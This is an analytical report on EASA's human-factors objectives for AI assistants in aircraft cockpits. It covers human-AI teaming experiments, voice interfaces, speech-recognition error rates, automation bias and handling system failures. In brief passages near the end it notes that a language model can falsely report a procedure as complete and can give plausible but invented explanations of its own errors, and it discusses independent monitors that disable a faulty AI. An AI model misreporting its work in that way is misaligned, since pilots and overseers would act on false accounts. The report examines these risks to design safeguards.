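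Design B also has a drawback, because it produces 16 disagreements instead of five, too many for a pilot to discuss on approach. An applicant should therefore report how often each member is right as well as how often they agree, and show that the system raises the disagreements that matter. A freeze test cannot show which disagreements the system raises, because it stops the exchange it would need to measure.

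### Experiments with machine teammates

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues studied this exchange in a long series of experiments with a simulated drone. In the set-up from *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, a pilot, a photographer and a navigator fly 40-minute missions and try to photograph as many ground targets as possible. Each has a different task, so they have to exchange information about the targets. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a 2011–2016 project that studied how people coordinate with a synthetic teammate. The teammate was a software pilot, built on a computer model of human cognition, that communicated by text message.

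The main comparison, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Christopher Myers, 2018), involved 30 teams. The pilot was the software in ten teams, an inexperienced person in ten, and an experimenter playing an experienced pilot in ten. The teams with the software did as well over a whole mission as those with an inexperienced human pilot, but processed individual targets less efficiently. The teams with the experienced pilot did better than both on the other measures, including team situation awareness.

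To measure awareness, the researchers introduced "roadblocks", unexpected problems that team members could overcome only by combining what each had. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, reports that teams of people and machines scored significantly lower on this measure than all-human teams. It attributes the difference to the software failing to anticipate what the others needed, especially when something unexpected happened. The researchers distinguished "pushing" information (sending it before anyone asks) from "pulling" it (asking for it). In a 2017 analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that pushing was more strongly associated with good performance than pulling.

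This finding is directly relevant to HF-02. If a system only answers questions, the pilot must ask for every piece of information, and a pilot who is unaware of a fuel leak will not ask about it. The drone results are otherwise dated, because the software could handle only a narrow range of messages and current language models are far better at conversation. An applicant would still have to test whether a modern system volunteers the right information at the right time, because fluency does not guarantee it.

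*Who/What is My Teammate* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human teams, two kinds of mixed human-AI team and AI-only teams in NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation. The mixed teams had higher team situation awareness and higher scores than the all-human teams. Members' perceptions of their team's shared understanding did not predict its performance, so an applicant should not rely on pilots' impressions of teamwork.

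The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks were different. In the drone missions, the software had to obtain and pass on information through conversation, which was its main weakness. An AI system that can read the state of an emergency simulation directly and respond quickly has an advantage. A cockpit combines both kinds of work. A Level 2B system may be excellent at tracking fuel and traffic from sensor data but poor at working out what a controller's hesitant remark means for the pilot's plan.

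Recent work has made less progress on measuring both human and AI awareness. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) identifies the alignment of human and AI-generated awareness as a new problem, but offers a theoretical framework, not a test. The fighter-aviation framework and the digital co-pilot concept are also design proposals. The AdaptiveCoPilot experiment did not test whether the pilot and the software had the same picture of the flight.

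*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) examined how people learn what to expect of an AI teammate. Sixty people worked with an AI agent in a simulated surveillance mission. Some first read documentation about the agent, some practised with it and some had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared group. Those who read the documentation adopted these strategies fastest, but reading also made them cautious, which held down their scores. Those who practised were more willing to experiment but reported a weaker understanding of how the agent worked.

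EASA similarly expects training to help pilots interpret a system's behaviour during a flight, which it calls "latent explainability". The experiment suggests that an airline should combine written material with simulator practice. The practice should include cases in which the system's picture of the situation is wrong, so that pilots learn to recognise such errors before they meet one in flight.

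## Talking to the system

If a pilot and a system understand a situation differently, they can only correct this by exchanging information, which is why EASA calls communication "paramount" for collaboration. They also have to communicate to agree on a new division of tasks. At Level 2A the division is already settled, so the system can work without a conversation. It still has to give feedback on its decisions and actions, but an assistant that sets the flaps for landing could do this with a line of text on a display.

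A poor interface can undo the benefits of a good system. EASA warns that poor interaction can damage users' trust in the whole system and even force them to turn it off.

### Whether Level 2B requires speech

EASA covers communication in Objectives HF-10 to HF-25 of Issue 02, and most of them depend on how the system communicates. For example, HF-10 begins "If spoken natural language is used". Spoken natural language is ordinary conversational speech, whereas procedural language consists of fixed phrases.

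| Objectives | Apply if the system uses | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| HF-10 to HF-15 | Natural speech | Understanding requests, repairing errors, taking turns, stating limits |
| HF-16 | Procedural speech | Making the phrases easy to learn |
| HF-17 to HF-20 | Gestures | Recognising and acknowledging them |
| HF-21 | Natural speech | Switching speech off |
| HF-22 and HF-23 | Either kind of speech | Measuring the dialogue and changing the kind of speech |
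| HF-24 and HF-25 | Anything | Choosing and changing the means of communication |

The text of these objectives does not mention an AI level. EASA notes that the preceding group, HF-01 to HF-09, applies to Level 2B, but it includes no such note for these objectives. An applicant with a Level 2A assistant that talks should therefore check the table of objectives in EASA's chapter on proportionality rather than assume that the assistant is exempt.

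The conditional wording implies that a Level 2B system does not have to speak. Under HF-02, EASA accepts visualisations as an alternative to conversation. Under HF-21, the end user must be able to switch natural speech off and continue by other means, so a system that does speak must also be able to collaborate without speech.

In the means of compliance for HF-24, however, EASA seems to assume that the system supports voice. It writes that "voice is used" when the end user's hands are busy, without limiting this to systems that have the feature. The practical case for speech is also strong in a cockpit. A system could draw two descent paths on a screen and let the pilot tap one, but a pilot who is flying by hand in turbulence can't easily type a third option. A planning controller at a desk could manage without speech much more easily.

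### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a height restriction, with the system controlling the speed. The pilot says, "Give me two fifty."

Under HF-10, the system should process the request and acknowledge the pilot's intention. In the sequence EASA describes, the system detects speech, recognises that it calls for a response, extracts the intent and acts on it. Recognising when to respond may be difficult, because the pilot could be talking to a colleague. The intent can also be ambiguous, since "two fifty" could mean a speed of 250 knots, a heading of 250 degrees or flight level 250 (about 25,000 feet).

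EASA wants the end user to be able to detect wrong interpretations easily, so the system's acknowledgement should state how it interpreted the request. "Okay" only confirms that the system heard something, but if the system replies "Speed, two five zero knots", a pilot who wanted a heading can object. For a change that is hard to reverse, the system should give the full acknowledgement before it acts.

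The system then tells the pilot, "Airbrake at ten miles", meaning ten miles before the restriction. EASA distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In a misunderstanding, the listener misses part of the literal meaning. A radio call might drown out "at ten miles", and the pilot would extend the airbrake immediately. In a misinterpretation, the listener hears every word but fills in the unstated part differently from what the speaker meant. The pilot might assume ten miles from the runway and extend the airbrake far too late.

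HF-11 and HF-12 make the system responsible for noticing these errors. It can't observe what the pilot understood, so EASA expects it to monitor the pilot's replies and use of the controls. In both cases above, the only sign may be an airbrake lever that moves at the wrong time, and even that is not conclusive because the pilot may have decided to slow down earlier. The system should therefore ask ("Airbrake now?") before it corrects the pilot. EASA includes questions about the end user's intent among the possible responses.

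HF-12 attributes misinterpretation to the end user, but some of the warning signs EASA lists under it fit a misinterpretation by the system. One is that the end user makes the same request several times in a short period. A pilot who has said "two fifty" three times has probably understood the situation, and the system has probably set the wrong thing. An applicant who followed HF-12 literally could build a system that explains itself to a pilot who is right. It would be safer for the system to restate its own understanding first.

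Under HF-13, EASA suggests repairing a misunderstanding by repeating the message with emphasis on the misunderstood part, asking questions, adding context or reasons, speaking louder, or adding a visual or tactile signal. It does not match these remedies to causes, but the applicant should. Repeating "Airbrake at ten miles" helps a pilot who missed the last three words, but not one who is measuring the distance from the runway instead of the restriction. "Airbrake ten miles before the restriction" would help both, as would a mark on the navigation display.

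If a controller calls while the system is speaking, the system has to stop, because under HF-14 it should not interfere with other communication. EASA wants it to follow the norms of human conversation by letting one speaker talk at a time, not interrupting, and noticing cues that a turn is over, such as a falling tone of voice or a closing word. The system may interrupt with an urgent message if nobody is dealing with the emergency.

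These cues are not always reliable. A pilot may pause halfway through a sentence to read a display, and EASA accepts that the system may miss the non-verbal cues that people pick up. An interrupted message can also go out of date. If the aircraft passes the ten-mile point during the controller's call, the system should discard the old message and produce a new one based on the current situation.

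Finally, under HF-15 the system should provide information about its capabilities and limitations. EASA is concerned that human-like speech makes people too optimistic about what a system can do, but its means of compliance only describes the problem. One sensible rule is that the system should never treat missing data as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the pilot asks about ice on the wings and the system has no ice sensor, it should say "I have no ice data" rather than "No ice detected", which would be true but dangerous.

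### Fixed phrases and gestures

Procedural language avoids many of these problems by removing the ambiguity. EASA compares it with the standard phrases that pilots and controllers use on the radio. Each message has a parameter, a value and, if necessary, a qualifier, and is acknowledged in a set form. "Speed, two five zero, knots" can't be mistaken for a heading, and it is obvious if part of the message is missing.

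The drawback is that the end user has to remember the phrases. EASA therefore asks in HF-16 for a syntax that is easy to learn and apply, but it provides no means of compliance. An applicant could test pilots some weeks after training, while they are busy with another task, because they may struggle during an engine failure to recall a phrase they knew well in the classroom.

Fixed phrases also limit what the pilot can discuss. They work well for commands, but a pilot asking whether a longer route would avoid the late descent would need a phrase for that question and another for the follow-up. Level 2B involves negotiation and argument, which are the hardest kinds of talk to script. A reasonable design would use fixed phrases for commands that change something on the aircraft and natural speech for discussing what to do.

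Gestures are even more limited, as EASA treats them as one-way communication in which the system tracks the end user's body or eye movements. Under HF-17, a gesture should have an intuitive link to its command, and opposite commands should have opposite gestures, such as pointing a finger up to climb and down to descend. The system should ignore unintentional gestures (HF-18), recognise intended ones (HF-19) and acknowledge them (HF-20), perhaps with a pulsing green light. It should avoid red, which is reserved for warnings in cockpits.

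HF-18 and HF-19 are hard to satisfy together because a pilot who points upwards while telling a colleague about a cloud makes the same movement as one commanding a climb. The applicant could require a second action to confirm a gesture, but a button might then be simpler. EASA also rules out gestures when the pilot needs their hands for something else, as in much of the busiest flying.

### Switching speech off

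Speech recognition can get worse during a flight, for example because of noise or changes in the pilot's voice under stress. Under HF-21, the end user should be able to turn off natural speech and use other means instead. EASA considers a mute button insufficient because it would leave the system with no way to convey information. The system has to offer an alternative such as a screen or a keypad, confirm that the alternative is working, and provide a way back to speech. It should also announce when its speech recognition has become too poor to continue.

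To do that, it has to measure how well the conversation is going, which is the subject of HF-22. EASA gives no means of compliance for this objective, but it observes elsewhere that users will notice the system getting fewer requests "right first time". The share of requests it gets right first time would be a practical measure. If 95% of attempts succeed and each is independent, only one request in 400 needs a third attempt. At 70%, about one in 11 does, which a busy pilot would find hard to tolerate.

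But a count of repeated requests misses the worst errors. If the system sets the wrong heading and the pilot doesn't notice, the request looks like a success, so the measure should also include later corrections to what the system did. The applicant can check the measure against flight recordings, since EASA wants the recorded data to let investigators identify when communication between the system and the end user degraded.

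EASA contradicts itself on what should happen when noise or affected speech degrades the natural speech interface. In introducing the means of compliance for HF-21, EASA writes that procedural language "is not an alternative" in this situation. But under HF-23, the system should be able to move between natural and procedural speech, and the means of compliance is to switch to procedural speech when performance degrades.

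Both statements can be right if they apply to different problems. HF-21 would apply when noise prevents the system from recognising the words, since fixed phrases pass through the same microphone and recogniser and are affected too. HF-23 would apply when the system recognises the words but can't work out what the pilot means, because fixed phrases remove the ambiguity.

A speech recogniser that only has to choose among 50 known phrases can tolerate more noise than one that has to handle any sentence, and radio phraseology itself evolved for poor channels. EASA's "not an alternative" is therefore probably too strong for noise, but it is good advice for stress, because a pilot under severe stress would find it hard to switch to a stricter syntax and remember it.

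The applicant should design the system to distinguish failures to recognise speech from failures to understand it, and to choose the fallback accordingly. When in doubt, a screen or keypad is safer because it avoids both problems.

HF-24 and HF-25 extend the same idea to normal operations. The system should use whichever channel is free, such as a display while the pilot is talking to a controller. Under HF-25, it should adapt automatically to the end user's state and preferences, but EASA wants it to begin by proposing the change and letting the end user override it. This is sensible because a pilot waiting for a spoken answer may miss one that appears on a screen.

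### How well machines recognise aviation speech

CORDIS's *Solutions for voice interaction towards natural crew assistant* describes an EU research call for a voice-based cockpit assistant that developers only had to take to technology readiness level 3, an experimental proof of concept. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but it is still difficult in aviation.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *ATCCaps* (2026), a version of the Whisper speech recogniser adapted to air traffic control had a word error rate of 14.9% on the dataset's own radio recordings and 20.0% on another collection. Many of the remaining errors involved long call signs, place names and dense phraseology, where mistakes are most likely to matter.

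Recording conditions strongly affect speech recognition accuracy. *ASTRA* (2026), which presents a training simulator for controllers, cites 2024 results by van Doorn and colleagues. Their adapted Whisper models had a word error rate of 1.19% on ATCOSIM, a set of recordings from simulations, but 16.74% on ATCO2, which contains real radio traffic. (*ASTRA* also gives 16.74% as the unadapted model's score on ATCOSIM, so one of the two may be a copying error.) An applicant who tested only in a quiet simulator could greatly overestimate how well the system would work in service.

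If errors were independent, a recogniser with a 15% word error rate would transcribe a ten-word instruction perfectly about 20% of the time (0.85^10), and one with a 1.19% rate would do so about 89% of the time. These figures exaggerate the danger, because real errors cluster and many are harmless, but they show why word error rate is a poor measure for HF-10. The applicant should report how often the system gets the instruction's intent and numbers right.

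Call signs are a good test of this because a system that gets one wrong may apply an instruction to the wrong aircraft. *ATCCaps* also tested a model that matches a recording directly with a call sign. The model was right about 89% of the time on the dataset's own recordings and 77% on the other collection. The reported scores imply that half of the test pairs matched, so guessing would have scored 50%.

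Noise is a particular concern. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) points out that developers optimise most models for standard conditions, and that loud noise can make an unprepared model perform drastically worse or "hallucinate" words that nobody spoke. It proposes using the command and the aircraft's coordinates to recover the call sign even if the transcript is completely wrong.

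A cockpit system could use context in the same way. If the aircraft is already flying at 250 knots, "two fifty" is probably a heading. But a system that relies heavily on context will tend to mistake unexpected requests for expected ones, and pilots make their least expected requests in emergencies. The system should use context to choose which question to ask the pilot, and the pilot's answer should determine how it interprets the request.

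Figures for radio speech are only a rough guide to conversation inside a cockpit. The pilot's speech would reach the system through a headset microphone, without radio distortion, which should help. But the pilot would speak less predictably than on the radio, possibly over alarms or through an oxygen mask. The applicant would also have to test the system with a range of accents, the subject of *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025).

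### What recognition errors mean for the objectives

Safety depends heavily on the acknowledgement required by HF-10. Suppose a pilot makes 100 spoken requests in a flight, the system misinterprets five, and the pilot catches nine in ten of those errors from the acknowledgement. On average, one error would go unnoticed every two flights. The applicant therefore has to measure both how often the system gives a wrong acknowledgement and how often pilots catch it when they are busy.

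Recognition errors make HF-11 and HF-12 even harder to meet, because the system has to judge the pilot's understanding from speech it may have transcribed incorrectly. Pilots already repeat clearances back to controllers so that controllers can catch mistakes. Suppose a system checks a five-word readback by comparing it with the original word for word. With a 15% word error rate, and again assuming independent errors, it would transcribe only 44% of correct readbacks perfectly. The rest would look wrong, and under HF-13 the system would start repairing conversations that had gone well.

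A better system would compare only the parts that matter, such as the altitude, and ask for confirmation when it was unsure of them. Language models suit this task because they can recognise when two differently worded messages mean the same thing. *SCOPE* (2026) proposes a language model for monitoring readbacks in air traffic control, which is close to what HF-11 describes.

### Language models in the cockpit

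A language model could also conduct the conversation itself, but it would then have to act correctly on what it understood. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 language models in the role of pilot monitoring. The tests assumed that a human-style pilot flying kept control of the flight path, while the model read instruments and operated systems such as fuel pumps in a simulated cockpit. The 73 emergency tasks came from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. The models communicated by text and software commands, without speech, and did not have the handbooks.

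Each model attempted every task three times. An attempt succeeded only if the model met all the goals without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of attempts, and the weakest in 12.3%. In about two-thirds of the failed attempts across all models, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but missed something else the procedure required.

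The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%). Its overall score implies that it succeeded in 42 of 102 attempts on the other 34. Yuan and colleagues found that models omitted steps they had completed in other attempts at the same task. An applicant who demonstrated each emergency only once could easily miss this inconsistency.

Newer models would probably score higher, and so would a model with access to the handbook. Handbook access matters because some failures came from reasoning that was plausible for aircraft in general but wrong for the specific aircraft. A pilot would find these mistakes hard to catch in conversation because the explanation sounds right.

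The results also show a gap in HF-10. A system can understand "Restart the engine", acknowledge it correctly and then leave out a step. A pilot may mistake acknowledgement of the intention for confirmation that the work is complete. The system should report completion separately and base that report on the actual positions of the switches and valves, because a language model can write "restart procedure complete" even when it is not true.

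### Whether EASA's texts admit language models

In Issue 02, EASA mentions a language model as an example of a natural speech interface under HF-10. But it limits the document's scope to machine learning, including deep learning, and leaves generative AI based on large language models for later issues.

According to a summary by the blogger mefby, the newest draft, Proposed Issue 03, explicitly includes large language models and allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be and careful evaluation of their performance. EASA did not mention language models when it announced the draft. NPA 2025-07, the draft closest to becoming regulation, leaves generative AI for later. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies to discuss. Ryan reported that research on them was on the agenda of EASA's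 AI conference that month.

Manufacturers are moving ahead before the rules are in place. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists pilot assistance among the intended uses.

If EASA keeps strict limits on criticality, an applicant could separate the language model from the aircraft's controls. The model would turn the pilot's request into one of a fixed set of commands. Conventional software would then check the command and reject, for example, a speed above the limit for the current flap setting. The software would also generate the acknowledgement directly from the command, so if the model had wrongly turned "two fifty" into a heading command, the pilot would hear "Heading, two five zero" before the aircraft began to turn.

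## Managing human errors and system failures

Pilots will sometimes mishear a system, misread it or trust it when it is wrong. EASA has had a rule about such errors in large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, since 2007. The rule before it, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires each item of equipment to suit its intended function. CS 25.1302 requires the equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. Under paragraph (d), the equipment must also, as far as practicable, let the crew manage foreseeable errors made in good faith when using it. The paragraph does not cover errors of skill in manual flying.

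EASA accepts three kinds of protection against pilot errors such as lowering the flaps while the aircraft is still too fast for them, listed here roughly in order of preference. First, the equipment can help the pilot notice the error or recover from it, for example with a warning. Second, it can make the effects of the error obvious, provided the aircraft can still land safely. Third, it can discourage or block the error, for example with a lock on the flap lever.

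EASA's guidance on the rule also contains two warnings relevant to AI. Manufacturers used to justify designs that invited errors by arguing that training would compensate, an argument EASA now considers often inappropriate. EASA also knows of no validated method for reliably predicting how often crews will make errors. If nobody makes an error in a simulator trial, the scenarios may have been too easy.

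In Issue 02, EASA treats CS 25.1302 as still valid for AI-based systems. It expects no change to the certification rules for Level 2A, but it expects new guidance and possibly amended specifications for Level 2B. Predictability is one likely difficulty. Under the existing guidance, a crew should be able to see what an automated system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. This is harder to show when the division of tasks can change during the flight.

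### How AI may change the errors people make

EASA goes through five classical types of human error and predicts how AI will affect each:

| Error | What goes wrong | What EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The end user acts on a wrong output without checking it | More likely from 1B to 2A, and again from 2A to 2B |
| Omission | The end user leaves a task undone, thinking the system has it | A new risk when people and systems share tasks |
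| Slip | The end user intends the right action but performs another, such as pressing "accept" for "reject" | More significant between 1B and 2B, with more outputs to acknowledge and approve |
| Lapse | The end user forgets something | No reduction, and heavy users may forget to look things up |
| Mistake | The end user misreads or misapplies an output | Possibly more, especially if nobody updates the system's training data |

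EASA gives no data for these predictions. The one about errors of commission is the most convincing, because a pilot at Level 1B usually has to carry out the advice and so has a chance to reconsider it. At Level 2A the system carries out the action, and at Level 2B the pilot may learn of a decision only afterwards.

The prediction about slips is weaker. A Level 2B system makes some decisions relatively independently, so it might ask for fewer approvals than a 2A system, and this kind of slip could be most common at 2A. CS 25.1302 excludes only errors of manual flying skill, although EASA writes that it excludes slips. Pressing the wrong button on a screen is not an error of manual flying skill, so paragraph (d) already covers it.

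### Preventing and catching errors

Objectives HF-26 to HF-30 cover how to manage these errors. Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise errors caused by the design. One of EASA's examples is a design that makes users read a value in one field, remember it and type it into another. Its remedies are mostly ordinary good practice, such as finding out what users need, keeping the interface simple and consistent, and testing it with as broad a range of users as possible.

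A pilot who has to copy the landing weight this way might type 46 tonnes instead of 64. Under HF-28, the system should tolerate end-user errors, and EASA suggests checking that the input has the expected format, but 46 would pass that check. The correct approach speed varies with the square root of the weight, so if it should be 135 knots, the system will calculate 135 × √(46/64), or about 114 knots. EASA describes a tolerant system as one that continues to perform as intended despite the error, which no system can do here unless it first detects that the weight is wrong.

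HF-29 concerns error detection. The system should display the input or read it back before acting on it, so that the pilot can cancel or correct it. This helps with a typing error, but not if the pilot also remembers the weight as 46. A better check is to subtract the fuel burned from the take-off weight and flag any large difference from the entered weight. EASA describes a similar check, in which the system alerts the pilot if an expected change of radio frequency does not occur when the aircraft enters busy airspace.

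Under objective HF-30, the system should inform the end user efficiently once it has detected an error. EASA provides no means of compliance for this objective. A message such as "Landing weight 46, expected 64" would meet it, because the message identifies the problem and suggests the correction.

HF-27 deals with errors in what EASA calls human-AI resource management, which extends crew resource management to teams that include an AI-based system. These errors can result from poor communication, differing understandings of the situation, the end user's failure to keep to the allocation pattern, a breakdown in teamwork, an incomplete cross-check or unclear authority.

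EASA's guidance on problems of authority and teamwork is uneven. For authority, EASA notes only a possible cause, that a Level 2B system can argue for its preferred result, and offers no remedy. For teamwork, it refers the applicant to HF-25, but probably means HF-26, because HF-25 is about switching between speech and displays.

The advice on cross-checks is much more demanding. If a system replaces one of two people, the revised procedures should be at least as effective as the two-person procedures. An applicant can't show this without knowing how many errors the second person caught, and few companies are likely to have measured that.

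### A task that nobody is doing

EASA's version of an omission error deserves a closer look because it can happen even when both sides follow the handover procedure.

Suppose a Level 2B system is managing the engines in cruise. It sets the thrust and switches on the engine anti-ice, which keeps ice off the intakes in cold cloud. Before the descent, the pilot says, "I'll take the engines", meaning the thrust. The system interprets this as both tasks and answers, "You have the engines." The pilot confirms.

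The pilot now expects the system to handle icing, but the system lists the task as the pilot's. Descending at 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft spends three minutes in a cold cloud 6,000 feet thick with the anti-ice off. Requiring each side to keep a task until the other confirms does not prevent this, because the pilot has confirmed.

Under HF-27, the end user should have a complete list of who has each task. If the system had replied, "You have thrust and anti-ice", the pilot could have objected immediately. A display listing "Anti-ice: pilot" would give the pilot a second chance to object, provided they looked at it.

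The system could also catch the error later by detecting that the aircraft is in cold cloud with the anti-ice off. This requires it to keep monitoring a task after handing it over. EASA expects the system to diagnose problems only within its current allocation pattern, which no longer includes the anti-ice. The system would be safer if it monitored every task in the allocation scheme, using the data it already needs to take any of them back.

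A Level 2A system could cause the same error if a pilot misremembered the predefined pattern.

### How often people miss automation failures

Psychologists have studied over-reliance on automation since the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called it automation bias, the use of automated cues in place of one's own checks. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes mishandled a change of altitude, heading or radio frequency. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. All the pilots who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

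In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students with and without an automated aid as they monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

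The first kind of error in the experiments, called an omission, was failing to notice a problem because the automation gave no alert. EASA uses "omission" for a misunderstanding about who has a task, so the experiments are better evidence for what EASA says about lapses, where users assume that the AI "has it covered".

Some obvious remedies for automation bias worked poorly. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two people were as likely as one to miss a failure or follow bad advice. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This makes sense, because a warned user can question each recommendation but has nothing to question when the system gives no alert. The most promising remedy for missed failures is still doing the task by hand for a short period, as in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's 1996 experiment.

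These experiments used conventional automation and tested students rather than pilots. There is less evidence from pilots using modern AI. The AdaptiveCoPilot experiment, in which pilots made more errors with the guidance, was very small. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), Barry Kirwan of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL writes that the ways people and AI fail together are barely known. He considers "complacency" a catch-all term, because nobody can predict from a design when it will occur. He asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if users are likely to be complacent and the AI can fail. In his view, AI may stop being just more automation at the step from Level 2A to Level 2B.

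Kirwan suggests simulations that last for months instead of days. The case for them is strong because a short experiment has to include several failures, whereas a certified system should fail rarely. If a system fails once in 1,000 flights, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year sees a failure about every two and a half years. Pilots in service would have much more time to lose the habit of checking than pilots in an experiment, and might well miss more failures.

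EASA seems to be moving towards treating over-reliance as something to measure. Issue 02 includes it among the ethics objectives, under which the system should bear "no risk" of creating it, a standard no useful system could meet. Slides by Waller from November 2025 show EASA moving over-reliance to human factors, where an applicant could test for it with realistic failures. 120magl lists error management among the subjects of DS.AI.170 in NPA 2025-07.

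EASA warned in its September 2026 conference paper that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs. A pilot who has seen one serious failure may ignore the next correct warning, so reducing trust in general would not solve the problem.

### What a failing system should tell the user

EASA's objective HF-06 concerns complex situations in abnormal operations, and HF-31 to HF-34 concern system failures. HF-06 belongs to the group that applies to Level 2B. EASA's text does not restrict HF-26 to HF-34 in this way, so a Level 2A applicant should check the table of objectives.

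Under HF-06, the system should:

- identify the problem, including whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output or depends on unreliable information;
- share the diagnosis and the root cause;
- describe a way to resolve the problem, such as a restart or withdrawing the system from use;
- explain the operational consequences.

Under a corollary, the system should be able to process and act on the end user's arguments when the user disagrees. For example, a pilot might point out that a sensor the system has declared faulty was iced over and has since recovered.

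EASA's definition of an abnormal situation is broad enough to include extreme weather, closed airspace and strikes, but its means of compliance deals mostly with faults in the system and the services it relies on. An applicant that followed only the means of compliance could build a system that diagnoses its own faults well but cannot help when an airport closes.

The later objectives repeat some of this. The system should diagnose a failure (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32), help carry it out (HF-33) and inform the end user that logs of failures are kept (HF-34). Parts of the guidance seem better suited to an office than a cockpit. Under HF-32, for instance, EASA suggests giving users an expected repair timeline and channels for seeking support. This could help a controller with technicians on duty, but a pilot on approach mainly needs to know what has stopped working and what to do instead.

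### Whether a failing system can diagnose itself

How well a system can diagnose its own failures depends on the fault. In EASA's example, a system that issues clearances to aircraft by voice should detect that its transmitter has failed. It could do this by listening for its own transmissions on a separate receiver. The fault is outside the model, so the part doing the diagnosis still works.

A system that has crashed can't report its own failure, but a separate device can check for a signal from the system every second and warn the crew if the signal stops.

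Wrong output is the hardest failure to manage because a model cannot always detect its own errors. EASA's explainability objectives call for the system to indicate its confidence and to monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for. This could work for a camera system that encounters fog but was not trained on it, but a model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence in familiar conditions.

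EASA describes a stronger protection under Objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, on safety risk mitigation. A monitor checks the model's output and, if necessary, disables the system and hands over to a traditional backup. EASA considers this protection more likely to be necessary at higher AI levels and in more critical functions, and says it may have to be independent of the machine-learning component. EASA presents it as a way to cover gaps in explainability and learning assurance, and does not connect it with HF-06 or HF-31. The connection matters because an independent monitor covers the faults that self-diagnosis is likely to miss.

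How much the monitor helps depends on how independent it is of the system. Suppose the system produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 flight hours and detects 90% of these cases itself, so one case in 10,000 hours gets through. A fully independent monitor that catches 90% of the remainder reduces this to one in 100,000. But suppose half of the remaining cases come from a sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those despite working as designed. It then catches only 45% of the remainder, and one case in about 18,000 hours gets through.

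The applicant should be especially careful with explanations from language models. A model can give a plausible reason for its mistake that has nothing to do with the actual cause. Such an explanation may give engineers something to investigate after the flight, but a pilot shouldn't have to act on it.

The same concern applies to HF-33, under which the system proposes a solution, the end user confirms it and the system carries it out. This is reasonable if the fault lies elsewhere. But if a faulty sensor has led the system to blame the wrong engine, the pilot's confirmation may offer little protection, given how pilots responded to the false fire message in 1998. For actions that are hard to reverse, the crew should have evidence from a source the AI does not control.

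### When a collaborator drops out

Suppose a Level 2B system is controlling speed, handling the radio and monitoring fuel during a descent when it suddenly shuts down. The pilot must take over all three tasks at once and may not know the target speed, the last clearance or the fuel imbalance the system had been monitoring.

EASA wants the system to make the end user aware of the consequences of switching it off, including those the user would not have thought of. The system can do this before a planned shutdown but not after a crash, so a separate display that keeps working when the system fails should list the system's tasks and the latest values for each.

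The pilot also needs time to recover, because a sudden event can startle them and disrupt their thinking, usually for about 20 seconds according to Kirwan. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses almost 700 feet in that time. The backup should keep the aircraft safe for at least that long without the pilot's help, for example by having a conventional autothrottle take over speed control. The pilot can then follow the usual order of priorities, which is to fly the aircraft, navigate, and communicate.

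Crews can prepare more easily for the loss of a Level 2A system than a Level 2B system. A Level 2A assistant that configures the aircraft for landing has a known set of tasks, so an airline can train one procedure for its failure, such as checking the flaps and undercarriage and setting whatever is missing. A Level 2B system can divide tasks with the pilot in different ways and could fail during any of them, which may be too many cases for a crew to practise. A single fallback would help, in which certain tasks always go to conventional automation and the rest to the pilot.

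When the AI system fails, the pilot of a Level 2B aircraft also loses a source of second opinions just as the workload increases. Guidance under CS 25.1302 already requires the applicant to show that the crew can complete its tasks in abnormal conditions without excessive workload. A suitable test would be to remove the system without warning in its busiest allocation pattern and see whether the crew can continue safely. The crew should also be free to postpone a restart, because monitoring one during approach is a poor use of a pilot's attention.

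### Whether AI prevents more errors than it causes

People make many errors without AI, and an AI system could catch some of them. In 1989, one engine of a Boeing 737 failed and the crew shut down the other, which was working. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. A system that compared the crew's actions with the engine data might have warned them in time.

Machines can already catch serious human errors. Since the 1970s, ground-proximity warnings have alerted crews who were about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, and such accidents have become much rarer. This equipment only warns the crew, who still navigate. A Level 2B system would also take over tasks, so it could cause some errors as well as prevent others.

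Suppose crews make ten serious errors in 1,000 flights and the system catches eight, leaving two. If the system makes 20 serious errors of its own in those flights and the crews miss 40% of them, which is close to the rate in the 1999 student experiment, another eight get through. The total is still ten, so flying is no safer even though the system caught 80% of the crews' errors. If the system made only ten errors, four would get through and the total would fall to six.

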